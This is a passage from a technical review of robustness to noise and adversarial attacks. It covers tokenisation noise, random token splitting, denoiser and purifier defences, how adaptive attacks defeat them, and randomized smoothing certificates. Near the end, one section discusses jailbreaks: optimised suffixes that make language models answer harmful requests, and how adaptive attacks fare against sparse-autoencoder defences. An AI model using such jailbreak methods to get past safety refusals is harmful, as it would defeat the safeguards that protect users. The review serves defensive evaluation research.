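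Tao and colleagues tested whether noise makes different models worse in the same way. They scored nine sentence encoders by how well the similarity between their vectors matched people's ratings of how similar the sentences were. When they dropped each word with a probability of 10%, every encoder kept 87–89% of its original score. When they replaced each character with a random one at the same rate, the encoders kept 51–63%. Averaged over noise levels, the standard deviation between models was 2.2% of the mean for dropped words and 14.2% for changed characters.

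Changing 10% of characters damages 41% of five-letter words, while dropping 10% of words removes only 10%. This difference in strength doesn't explain why the models differ more under character noise. Dropping 30% of words lowered the scores to 63–65%, close to the best scores under 10% character noise, yet the models stayed within two percentage points of each other.

Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to tokenisation. A tokeniser splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Dropping a word removes its pieces and usually leaves the rest unchanged, but a misspelling can turn one familiar piece into several unrelated ones, and each tokeniser splits the misspelled word differently. They report that, at the same rate, character noise disturbs the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as word noise, partly because it involves more edits. A single changed character altered about 2.7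 to 3.7 tokens and a single dropped word 1.0 to 1.7, so the difference per edit is closer to two or three times.

Three further tests support the explanation:

- Among encoders with the same tokeniser, the spread under character noise fell from 14.2% to between 5.6% and 8.6%. However, encoders that share a tokeniser may also be similar in other ways.
- When Tao and colleagues kept the share of damaged characters fixed but grouped them into blocks of 12, fewer tokens changed and the spread fell from 14.3% to 5.6%.
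- They gave the same training to three ordinary encoders and to CANINE, which reads one character at a time and so has no larger pieces to break. Under 10% character noise, CANINE kept 70% of its score, compared with 49–55% for the others.

Models that read characters are fragile too, so tokenisation isn't the only cause. CANINE still lost 30% of its score, and noise also hurt Belinkov and Bisk's translation systems. Tao and colleagues add that when a word edit and a character edit affect the same number of tokens, the word edit moves the sentence vector about three times as far.

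Encoders with different designs lose a similar share of their score under word noise because of how they were trained. Tao and colleagues divided each of eight encoders' scores at noise rate $\varepsilon$ by its score on clean text, and fitted the results with a curve close to $e^{-k\varepsilon}$, where a larger $k$ means a faster decline. Before further training, $k$ ranged from 2.1 to 9.7. After they gave all eight the same contrastive training on pairs of related sentences, $k$ ranged from 1.41 to 1.57.

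Every encoder became much more robust to dropped words after training with a contrastive loss, although the training had no reconstruction task and the researchers added no noise to the sentences. A contrastive loss can therefore provide this robustness without denoising, which is relevant to the comparison missing from CDAE.

Tao and colleagues found the same pattern, with smaller differences, in 18 language models that generate text. They compared the models' next-token probabilities on clean and noisy text. The spread was 2.0% under word noise and 4.8% under character noise.

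### Carrying robustness from one noise to another

To make an encoder more robust to misspellings, Tao and colleagues replaced half of its contrastive training pairs with clean and misspelled versions of the same sentence. Under 10% character noise, the encoder then kept 59% of its score, up from 52%, but it scored slightly lower on clean text. The training helped only with character noise. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard errors slowed the decline under character noise about as much and kept the encoder's robustness to dropped words.

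The benefit seemed to carry over to language models that write text. Tao and colleagues continued training some models on text with character noise and others on text with word noise. Both kinds of training reduced the effect of character noise on the next-token probabilities from 0.30 to 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. The effect of word noise fell only from 0.17 to 0.15.

These results are less convincing than they look. The two averages cover different sets of models, nine for character noise and six for word noise. The baseline apparently had no extra training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the noise rather than the additional training. If much of it came from the training, that would explain why the two gains are identical.

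Better next-token probabilities also didn't always mean better answers. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models to sort news stories by topic and judge whether film reviews were positive. The table shows the models' accuracy after fine-tuning with and without character noise.

| Model and task | Clean text | 10% of characters changed | 30% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, news | 67% → 68% | 67% → 69% | 46% → 59% |
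| 1.5 billion parameters, reviews | 90% → 87% | 79% → 77% | 57% → 62% |
| 7 billion parameters, news | 76% → 72% | 76% → 73% | 61% → 66% |
| 7 billion parameters, reviews | 91% → 91% | 83% → 88% | 55% → 74% |

Noise training helped in all four cases when 30% of the characters were wrong, which is far more than in ordinary typing. At 10%, two of the four got slightly worse. Accuracy on clean text fell by three or four percentage points in two cases, although Tao and colleagues describe it as essentially unchanged.

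### Splitting the same text at random

Noise can also change a model's tokens without changing the text. A tokeniser normally turns "revolution" into a single token, but its vocabulary may also contain "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", which spell the same word. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, trained language models on random splits of this kind. The meaning stays the same because every character does, which avoids a problem CDAE has with strong edits.

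Researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters on questions about spelling, such as which of four words contains the most b's. They compared the standard split of text into tokens with two kinds of random split. StochasTok, an earlier method, repeatedly cuts a token into two smaller ones. The researchers' own method, Uniform-k, draws from all splits that differ from the standard one by a set number of changes.

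| Fine-tuning | Accuracy with standard splits | Accuracy with random splits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard splits only | 94.0% | 64.2% |
| StochasTok, one cut per ten tokens | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| StochasTok, one cut per token | 95.0% | 94.7% |
| Uniform-k, one cut per token | 94.8% | 97.6% |

Training on random splits removed the 30-point drop. With Uniform-k, the model did better on random splits than on standard ones, probably because smaller pieces make the letters easier to count.

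Steger and colleagues then attacked the models. Their program starts with the standard split, tries all splits within two changes of it, and keeps the one that most favours a wrong answer. It repeats this until it finds no improvement or reaches a step limit. The attack reduced the accuracy of the model trained on standard splits from 94% to 6.1%. The model trained with Uniform-k still got 69.6% right.

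This is a much bigger benefit than Gaussian noise alone gave image classifiers. One plausible reason is that an attacker on images can put the whole perturbation into a direction in which random noise is very small. A split either happens or doesn't, so the random splits in training include changes of the same kind and size as the attacker's. But Uniform-k's accuracy on random splits was between 89% and 98%, depending on the number of cuts in training, so testing on random splits would still have badly overestimated its accuracy under attack.

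The noise also has to cover the changes an attacker can make. StochasTok can only split a token into two pieces at a time, so it can't split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution", because neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. Steger and colleagues extended it to allow three-way splits, and the model became more robust to attacks that searched more widely. Making all the splits equally likely without adding new ones brought no significant improvement.

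The 69.6% is probably too high, because the attack explores only a small part of the possible splits. In a test on a much smaller model, also trained with Uniform-k, starting the search from a random split instead of the standard one reduced accuracy from 43% to 38%. Steger and colleagues also derive a theoretical limit on how far the output can change, but their proof applies only to attacks that replace tokens in place. It doesn't cover their own attack, because splitting a token makes the sequence longer and shifts all the later tokens.

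Steger and colleagues partly protected a Llama model with 8 billion parameters without training it. They gave the model five solved questions, again about spelling, before the one it had to answer. When they split the text of the solved questions at random, accuracy under attack rose from 18.8% to about 50%. The model's weights stayed the same, so much of the attack's original success must have depended on the contrast with normally split examples. On school science questions, with ten normally split examples, random splitting reduced the same model's accuracy only from 78% to 71%.

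Random splits do more harm when engineers use them from the start of training. Steger and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model from scratch with one cut for every two tokens. Its perplexity worsened from 29.8 to 53.1 on normally split text but improved from 475 to 30 on randomly split text. During fine-tuning, they could avoid this problem by randomly splitting only the questions and leaving the answers in standard form, so the model never had to produce unusual splits.

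They also tested whether this small model coped better with misspelled text, although its training hadn't deliberately included misspellings. Accuracy rose from 29% to 41% on questions with keyboard errors and from 35% to 50% on those with historical spellings, but fell from 59% to 41% on those with contractions and from 38% to 27% on those with abbreviations. Overall accuracy dropped slightly, from 37.5% to 36.2%. The groups seem to be small. The keyboard-error scores match 12 and 17 correct answers out of 41, so that gain may come from only five questions.

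## What happens when the attacker knows the denoiser

Engineers can put a trained denoiser in front of a classifier to clean each input. The combination often does very well against adversarial examples computed for the classifier alone. But those examples test only whether the denoiser can remove perturbations chosen to fool a different system.

### One longer network

If a denoiser $r$ passes its output to a classifier $F$, the whole system computes $F(r(x))$. This is a neural network with some extra layers, and an attacker who knows both parts can compute the gradient of its loss $L$ by the chain rule:

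$$\nabla_x L\big(F(r(x))\big) = J_r(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L\big(F(z)\big), \qquad z = r(x).$$

The Jacobian $J_r$ contains the information about which perturbations the denoiser shrinks and which it keeps or enlarges. A static attack leaves it out.

Take the linear denoiser from earlier, with $\sigma^2 = 1$. It multiplies a direction in which the data have variance 4 by 0.8, and a direction of variance 0.01 by about 0.01. Suppose the classifier's score is $x_1 + 5x_2$, where $x_1$ is the high-variance direction, and the class changes when the score reaches zero. For the clean input $(2, 0)$, an attack needs these lengths:

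| System and attack | Length needed to change the class |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.39 |
| With denoiser, attack direction computed without it | 7.8 |
| With denoiser, attack direction computed for the whole system | 2.0 |

The denoiser makes the system 5 times harder to fool, although the factor appears to be 20 when measured with the static attack. Most of the static attack's perturbation is along $x_2$, which the denoiser nearly erases, while the adaptive attack perturbs the input along $x_1$.

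The denoiser still helps in this example. But a non-linear denoiser can make things worse, because it may enlarge some perturbations. Even the ideal denoiser does this when two distant groups of clean data are both plausible.

### An early test on digits

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) tested denoisers against both kinds of attack. They trained four small classifiers on MNIST and made adversarial examples that fooled each one at least 99.6% of the time. Slightly blurring the images cut the smallest network's error on these examples from 99.9% to 43.5%.

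A denoising autoencoder did far better, reducing the error on the existing adversarial examples to 5.0%, even though Gu and Rigazio trained it only on digits with Gaussian noise ($\sigma = 0.1$). Another autoencoder, trained to turn adversarial examples back into the originals, reduced it to 2.3%. Autoencoders of this second type also worked on adversarial examples made for other classifiers, with error rates below 10% for every pairing.

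Gu and Rigazio then treated the autoencoder and the classifier as one network and computed new adversarial examples for it. With the autoencoder trained on adversarial examples, the average distortion needed to fool the system fell from 0.084 to 0.049, so the defended system was easier to fool than the classifier alone. Across the four classifiers, fooling the combined network took only 40% to 60% of the distortion needed without the autoencoder. They report the same weakness for the autoencoder trained on Gaussian noise, but give no figures.

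Their printed formula defines distortion as the mean squared change per pixel, but the reported numbers make more sense as the square root of that mean. On that reading, a distortion of 0.084 is a perturbation of length 2.4, and 0.049 is one of length 1.4. They also used one attack setting for a whole dataset instead of searching for the smallest successful change to each image, so smaller perturbations that succeed may exist for every version.

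Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder has more blind spots because its training doesn't involve the classification task. They attribute the blind spots of the denoiser trained on Gaussian noise to imperfect training. Better training might help, but even the ideal denoiser is very sensitive at some inputs.

They concluded that the classifier itself had to become less sensitive. Their deep contractive network adds a penalty on the Jacobian of each layer with respect to the layer below. The Jacobian of the whole network is the product of these, so making each one small limits how much a perturbation can grow near the training data. The penalty extends all the way to the classifier's output, so no later decoder can do the work instead. They compared it with plain noise injection on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units:

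| Version of the network | Error on clean digits | Average distortion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.6% | 0.087 |
| Autoencoder in front (trained on adversarial examples) | 1.9% | 0.051 |
| Gaussian noise on the input in training | 1.8% | 0.095 |
| Gaussian noise on the input and hidden layers | 2.0% | 0.099 |
| Contractive penalty | 2.0% | 0.102 |
| Contractive penalty and input noise | 2.2% | 0.108 |

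Fooling the best version took 24% more distortion than fooling the ordinary network, but attacks still succeeded on every version. Training with noise gave a small gain, similar to the moderate one Ford and colleagues later found. The autoencoder that had performed so well against old examples made the network more fragile.

### Hiding the parameters

*MagNet*, by Meng and Chen (2017), uses autoencoders trained on normal images in two ways. A detector rejects an input if the autoencoder reconstructs it badly, or if the classifier's output changes too much after reconstruction. A reformer replaces the remaining inputs with their reconstructions, which should lie closer to the data manifold.

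MagNet was over 99% accurate on MNIST against nine of ten attacks when the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence, counting rejected adversarial examples as correct decisions. When the attacker knew everything about both, accuracy fell to 0%, and Meng and Chen said they did not know how to prevent this. They proposed training many different autoencoders and picking one at random for each use, so that an attacker could know the design but not the parameters in use. This raised accuracy to 80%.

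Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested MagNet under the same assumption. They trained their own autoencoders using the published design and found that examples that fooled these also fooled the defender's. The attack made the system output a chosen wrong class 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. Autoencoders trained for the same task on the same data apparently share many weaknesses, whereas Meng and Chen's defense relied on those weaknesses being different.

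MagNet did make attacks somewhat longer. The average length rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner also tested two other defences, one that combines Gaussian noise in training with a cap on each unit's output, and APE-GAN, which trains a network to clean adversarial images:

| Defence | Attack length on MNIST | Attack length on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
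| Gaussian noise in training | 2.04 → 2.66 | 0.56 → 0.66 |
| Gaussian noise and capped outputs | 2.04 → 2.58 | 0.56 → 0.67 |
| APE-GAN | 2.04 → 2.17 | 0.43 → 0.72 |

All these attacks succeeded every time. Carlini and Wagner say MagNet and the other two defences each give a gain of about 30%, although the individual figures range from 6% to 67%.

They also looked at why APE-GAN failed. The attack had found perturbations that the cleaning network enlarged, so cleaning left the adversarial images about a third farther from the originals and made faint lines in them more pronounced.

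### A denoiser guided by the classifier

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, moved from digits to ImageNet. They trained their denoisers on 210,000 adversarial images instead of images with random noise. The images came from attacks on three undefended networks, including Inception v3, the classifier they wanted to protect.

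The first denoiser, a convolutional denoising autoencoder, lost fine detail at its bottleneck. The second, a U-net, has extra connections that carry detail past the bottleneck. Its cleaned images were much closer to the originals, with an average pixel error of 0.014 compared with 0.036 for the autoencoder, but it protected the classifier less well. The small perturbation left in its images grew from layer to layer of the classifier, and by the top it was almost as large as in an uncleaned image. Gaussian noise grew much less.

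So they changed the loss. Instead of comparing pixels, the new loss compares the classifier's scores $F$ for the clean image $x$ and the denoised image $\hat{x}$:

$$\|F(\hat{x}) - F(x)\|_1.$$

This is similar to the direct remedy for unstable features, in which the loss compares clean and perturbed features. Under attacks on the undefended Inception v3, Liao and colleagues report:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Pixel changes up to 4/255 | Pixel changes up to 16/255 |
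|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 58.3% | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| U-net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |
| U-net, classifier-score loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% |

The new denoiser left more pixel-level error than the attack had introduced. Liao and colleagues suggest that it works partly by adding helpful perturbations. A version that compares an earlier layer's features beat the 106 other teams in a 2017 competition that tested entries against attacks submitted by other participants.

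They call the attacks in this table "white-box" because the attacker knows the classifier, but concede in a footnote that the right word is "oblivious", since the attacker doesn't know about the denoiser. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) attacked the denoiser and classifier together and reduced accuracy to 0% with pixel changes of at most 4/255. They could also make the system output any class they chose, every time.

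The denoiser used no randomness and had ordinary gradients, so standard PGD worked unmodified. The whole gap between 75.2% and 0% comes from leaving the denoiser out of the original attack. Athalye and Carlini argue that safety against an oblivious attacker "is not useful", because any serious attacker will consider that a defence may be in place. Some later work still used this weak test. For example, Sivamani (2019), in *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*, reports 83.0% accuracy on MNIST for a similar denoiser against an attacker unaware of it.

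### When the gradient misleads

Even an attack on the whole system can make a defence look stronger than it is if the gradients are uninformative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker's gradient is zero, although changing a pixel by 0.1 still changes the rounded value. A gradient attack then finds nothing even if the system is easy to fool, a problem researchers call gradient masking.

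Evaluators often use an approximate derivative for cleaning steps that are hard to differentiate. The simplest approximation treats the cleaning step as if it returned its input unchanged, which works if the output stays close to the input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that this works well for blurring and JPEG compression but much less well for diffusion models, which noticeably alter even clean images. An attack of this kind may therefore fail because the approximation is poor, even if the defence is weak.

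Randomness causes a different problem. If the defence draws new noise each time, the gradient from one draw is the average gradient plus a random error. Suppose the error is $k$ times as long as the average gradient and points in a random direction. If the evaluator averages $n$ draws, the cosine between the estimate and the average gradient is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + k^2/n}}.$$

With $k = 5$, this is 0.20 for one draw, 0.27 for two and 0.67 for twenty. An attack with many steps can still succeed with poor estimates, as Gao and colleagues showed, but an attack with few steps may fail because it uses too few draws.

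Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a successful attack on a randomised system. Athalye and Carlini tested Pixel Deflection, a defence that swaps random pixels for nearby ones and then denoises the image. They counted a targeted attack as successful only if the system gave the chosen wrong answer in nine out of ten runs, and the attack still succeeded for 97% of images.

A few checks can reveal signs of gradient masking. An attacker who knows the system should do at least as well as one who doesn't. An attack that takes many small steps should beat one that takes a single large step, and an attack that can change the input by any amount should always succeed. Failing one of these checks suggests the attack is too weak, but passing them all doesn't prove it is strong enough.

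### Denoisers inside the network

In *Fortified Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018) put small denoising autoencoders between a classifier's hidden layers. They expected hidden vectors to lie on a flatter, simpler manifold than raw images do, which would make unusual vectors easier to recognise and correct.

For a hidden vector $h$ and Gaussian noise $\eta$, the next layer receives $g(f(h + \eta))$ instead of $h$. The researchers trained the denoisers and the classifier together, using both clean and attacked images. One part of the loss asks the denoiser to recover $h$ from a noisy copy. Another asks it to recover $h$ from the hidden vector of the attacked image, again with noise added. Their attacks took the denoisers into account:

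| Data and attack (largest pixel change) | Adversarial training alone | With hidden denoisers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one step (0.3) | 96.4% | 98.0% |
| MNIST, PGD (0.1) | 97.0% | 98.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD (0.1) | 77.9% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, one step (0.03) | 79.3% | 81.8% |

The gains are about 1 to 2.5 points, and the team says it has shown a benefit only alongside adversarial training. Recovering hidden vectors from random noise seems to add very little. When the team left out the loss on attacked images, accuracy on MNIST under the one-step attack was 96.5%, almost the same as with adversarial training alone.

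Even the MNIST gain may come from a weak baseline. Lamb and colleagues mention that using a slightly different activation function in every layer raised the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training to 99.2% under the one-step attack, above their own method's 98.0%.

The researchers also checked for gradient masking. Attackers with and without access to the network had similar success, and a PGD attack with no effective size limit brought accuracy to zero on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. But one result suggests that the one-step attack was weak. The fortified network scored 89.9% on Fashion-MNIST when that attack could change pixels by up to 0.1, and 91.3% when it could change them by up to 0.3, although larger changes should do more damage. The researchers apparently trained a separate network for each size, so this isn't conclusive. Still, the CIFAR-10 result uses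 only a one-step attack, and Zhang and colleagues' later figures show that high accuracy under such an attack can be poor evidence of robustness.

### Diffusion purification

DiffPure, introduced in 2022, cleans an image by adding noise and then removing it with a diffusion model. This approach, called diffusion purification, combines several of the difficulties just described. The cleaning is random and can take hundreds of denoising steps, and computing an exact gradient requires backpropagating through all of them.

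In the case from Liu and Wei mentioned earlier, later groups used better gradients to bring a purifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 down to about 46%. *NADD* (2026), which proposes its own purifier, gives one reason for such gaps. Some evaluations used the adjoint method, which saves memory by recomputing the steps backwards instead of storing them, and this can overstate accuracy under attack. The attacked purifier kept some of its accuracy, unlike the classifier-guided denoiser, but a stronger attack than those groups tried could lower it further.

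Researchers often limit their tests because attacks on purifiers take so much computation. With 100 attack steps, 20 noise draws per step and 100 denoising steps per draw, attacking one image takes 200,000 passes through the denoiser, plus the gradient computations. *NADD* uses 20 draws and a random subset of 512 images. If accuracy is near 50%, this sample gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which is too large to reliably separate two purifiers that differ by less.

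*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests purifiers that protect synthetic-speech detectors, but leaves a rival method out of the adaptive test because each evaluation would need three diffusion passes. The researchers expect the rival to behave like DiffPure, which is plausible but untested.

Cleaning methods that need less compute are easier to evaluate. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, accuracy with JPEG compression fell from 40.0% to 8.3% when the attacker knew about it. Accuracy with Gaussian noise fell by less, to 12.1%, but that attack used only two noise draws per step, so the figure may overstate the defense's robustness.

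*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also finds that purifiers rarely restore the original image. More often, they smooth or redirect the perturbation so that the classifier responds to it more uniformly. This fits the earlier finding that cleaned images can be farther from the originals than the attacked ones. An attacker can therefore use any perturbation that leads the classifier to mislabel the purifier's output, even if the purifier changes the perturbation.

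### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training puts the attack into the training objective. For network weights $\theta$, images $x$ with labels $y$, and a set $S$ of allowed perturbations, it aims for

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[\, \max_{\delta \in S}\; L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

Denoising training minimizes the average loss over random corruptions, while adversarial training minimizes the maximum loss over the perturbations an attacker is allowed to make. The perturbation that maximizes the loss depends on the network's current weights, so adversarial training computes a new attack after each update. Every attack used in training is therefore adaptive.

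The classifier-guided denoiser falls between the two. Liao and colleagues trained it on deliberate attacks, but they computed these only once, against networks without the denoiser. The denoiser learned to remove the original classifier's weaknesses, but its training did nothing to discourage it from introducing new ones.

In practice, the program can only approximate the maximum, and a poor approximation gives poor protection, as Zhang and colleagues found when they trained on one-step attacks. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean inputs in their comparison. Carlini and Wagner note that it increases the perturbation needed for a successful attack by significantly more than the 20–30% they measured for Gaussian noise with capped outputs.

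Denoisers have practical advantages. Liao and colleagues trained theirs for fewer than 30 passes over 210,000 images, while the adversarially trained network they compared it with needed about 200 passes over 1.2 million, or roughly 40 times as many image presentations. A purifier can also protect an existing classifier without retraining it. *Keep It Real* (2025) points out that a purifier should work independently of any robustness the classifier already has, so engineers can combine the two, though diffusion models require a lot of computation each time the system is used. These advantages matter only if the purifier keeps working after attackers learn about it, and *Keep It Real* adds that the robustness of defences has often been overstated when they were evaluated without tests tailored to them.

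### Noise and bottlenecks in language models

The best-known attacks on language models are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Some attackers use a program to compute text that they append to the request. Researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of requests that get a harmful answer.

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that adds random noise to the input's embeddings while the model is in use. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) reports that noise with $\sigma$ of about 0.01 to 0.04 cut the success rate of one gradient-based attack on the model Vicuna from 94% to 0%. For comparison, the NEFTune noise in the earlier 100-token example has a standard deviation of about 0.0045 per entry. How much the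 fall to 0% means depends on whether the attacker took the noise into account. The image defences also looked nearly perfect until someone attacked them as a whole.

Saiyed and colleagues' own experiments compare static and adaptive attacks directly. They insert a sparse autoencoder into a language model and replace the vectors at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions. It isn't a denoiser, since its training involves no corruption, but it also forces each vector through a restricted code. The hope is that the few active features leave less room for an attack. They tested six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, using about 218 harmful requests per model. With a gradient-based attack, the overall success rates were:

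| What the attacker sends | Original model | Model with sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 30.9% | 16.0% |
| With text computed against the original model | 59.4% | 17.5% |
| With text computed against the defended model | 26.8% | 23.2% |

The static attack succeeds 59.4% of the time without the bottleneck and 17.5% of the time with it. A fairer comparison tests each system against the attack designed for it, which raises the rate with the bottleneck to 23.2%. On this evidence, the bottleneck keeps most of its benefit when the attacker knows about it, unlike most of the image denoisers. For Gemma 9B, though, success on the defended model rose from 9.2% with the static attack to 38.1% with the adaptive one.

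The adaptive attack may have been too weak. On both Llama models, it did worse against the defended system than the static attack did. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the static attack, so a good adaptive attack should never do worse. On the defended 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the adaptive attack succeeded 14.2% of the time, while the harmful request alone succeeded 26.1% of the time. If the attacker uses whichever of the three works best on each model (the adaptive attack, the static attack or the request alone), the average success rate on the defended models is about 27%.

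That Llama model also complied with 26.1% of plain harmful requests after the researchers inserted the autoencoder, up from 18.8%. An imperfect reconstruction can apparently remove some of what makes a model refuse.

A search-based attack that doesn't need gradients succeeded against the defended models only 9.8% of the time. This is weak evidence for the defense, because the attack succeeded only 20.4% of the time against the original models, less often than the harmful requests did without it.

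Saiyed and colleagues argue that the defence doesn't work by masking gradients, because the attacker can compute them through the autoencoder. But a gradient that can be computed can still be of little use in finding a successful attack. The team found that the attack's gradients became more alike from step to step and that its loss stayed higher, which they describe as stagnation. This could mean that few successful attacks exist, or that the search gets stuck before finding them. For a similar reason, Bricken and colleagues declined to claim that their sparse networks were robust to attacks.

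Most of the results on how to configure the autoencoder also come from static attacks, which are computed against the original model. In Gemma 9B, the static attack succeeded 0.9% of the time when about 11 features were active and 21.2% when about 310 were. It succeeded 0.9% of the time with the autoencoder at layer 5 and 51.4% at layer 35. These figures show which settings block static attacks, but an attacker who knew the setting might do much better. In Qwen2.5, a seventh model tested separately, the static attack succeeded 32.4% of the time and the adaptive attack 38.2%.

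They also tripled the number of attack steps for 50 requests. The longer attacks computed against the original models did no better on the defended ones, and the researchers conclude that longer optimization doesn't easily get past the bottleneck. But they don't report the more important test, a longer attack computed against the defended model and tried on that same model. For attacks computed against the defended Llama model and tried on the original, the extra steps raised the success rate from 24% to 64%, so the shorter attacks had clearly not reached their limit.

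## Where random noise gives a guarantee

Attackers beat most of the denoisers in the last section by finding a perturbation that the defense had no guarantee against. Randomized smoothing can guarantee, for any classifier it is applied to, that no perturbation below a certain length changes the answer. The system makes many copies of an input, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how far an attacker has to move the input before the most common answer can change.

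### The theorem and its proof

Let $f$ be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give a noisy copy:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x + \varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose the leading class gets at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and every other class gets at most $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

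$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Gaussian function $\Phi$ used earlier. With two classes, $p_B = 1 - p_A$, and the certified radius simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99% of the votes agree, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

The proof for two classes is short. An attacker who shifts the input by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The base classifier still gives each point the same answer as before, so the attack only changes how often each point comes up. At the point $x + u$, the density of the shifted cloud divided by that of the original is

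$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta \cdot u}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which grows the further the point lies in the direction of the attack.

We know that $f$ gives the wrong answer on a share $1 - p$ of the original cloud, but not where. The attack does most damage if those errors are at the points that gain the most weight, which are all the points beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. To cut off a share $1 - p$ of the cloud, this boundary has to be at distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. The shift brings the centre of the cloud closer to it by $\|\delta\|$, so the share of correct votes is still at least

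$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is above one half when $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which proves the result. In the example, an attack of length 0.5 can reduce the 99% majority to 91% at worst, and one of length 1 to 63%.

Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error, but had to assume a flat boundary. In Cohen and colleagues' proof, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the proof needs no assumption about the network. They also show that the radius can't be improved using the vote shares alone, because any longer perturbation would change the majority vote of some base classifier with the same shares. Earlier proofs gave smaller radii. The bound in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gives a radius of about 0.95 for the same example.

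### What a finite number of votes can certify

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. Their program uses 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the leading class, then classifies 100,000 new copies and calculates a lower confidence limit for that class's share. It puts this limit into the formula, treating all remaining votes as if they went to a single rival. If the limit is one half or less, the program abstains. The confidence level is 99.9%, so for each input the program has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large.

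Even unanimous votes don't prove that $p$ is 1. If all $n$ copies get the same answer, the 99.9% lower limit is $0.001^{1/n}$, which sets a ceiling on the radius:

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Largest radius at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | $1.5\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | $2.5\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | $3.2\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | $3.8\sigma$ |
| 24 million | $5.0\sigma$ |

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and 100,000 copies, no image can have a certified radius above 0.95, however easy it is to classify. A larger radius requires more noise, which makes the copies harder to classify.

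The ceiling also explains why the noise in De³, the image-cleaning defence from the section on image experiments, couldn't provide such a guarantee. A certificate covers only attacks up to about four standard deviations long, for which the noisy copies of the clean and attacked images still overlap. The attack on De³ was 22 standard deviations long, so the two sets of noisy copies had almost no overlap.

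### The guarantee belongs to the vote

The theorem limits how much the vote can change, but not how the base classifier itself behaves. Suppose a network misclassifies every image within distance 1 of a certain photograph. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 150,528 pixel values, the noise vector has a length of about 194, so the noisy copies almost never land in that region. The vote can be unanimous and correct even though the network misclassifies the photograph without noise.

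For the same reason, a certificate doesn't imply that the encoder's features are stable. A feature can change sharply from one noisy copy to the next without affecting the vote, provided the final class usually stays the same. *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports a related measurement for images cleaned by a diffusion model. When the cleaning used strong noise, a vision network's summary vector for the cleaned image had a cosine similarity of only 0.60 with its vector for the original. Classification accuracy fell much less, from 94.9% to 80.6%.

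Training for stability under noise isn't enough either. Li and colleagues trained their classifier to give similar answers with and without noise, but they stress that their guarantee depends on adding noise when the classifier is in use, and they don't claim that the training alone makes it robust to attacks.

We could get a guarantee for a feature by averaging it over noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues note that later work extended the theorem to such averages, provided the feature stays between 0 and 1. If the average is 0.5, an attack of length $0.1\sigma$ can raise it to at most 0.54, and an attack of length $\sigma$ to at most 0.84. The guarantee applies only to the average, so a later system would have to use that instead of the output of a single run.

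A classifier's answers can be stable but wrong, as with one that labels every image a cat and so has an unlimited radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at radius $r$, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$.
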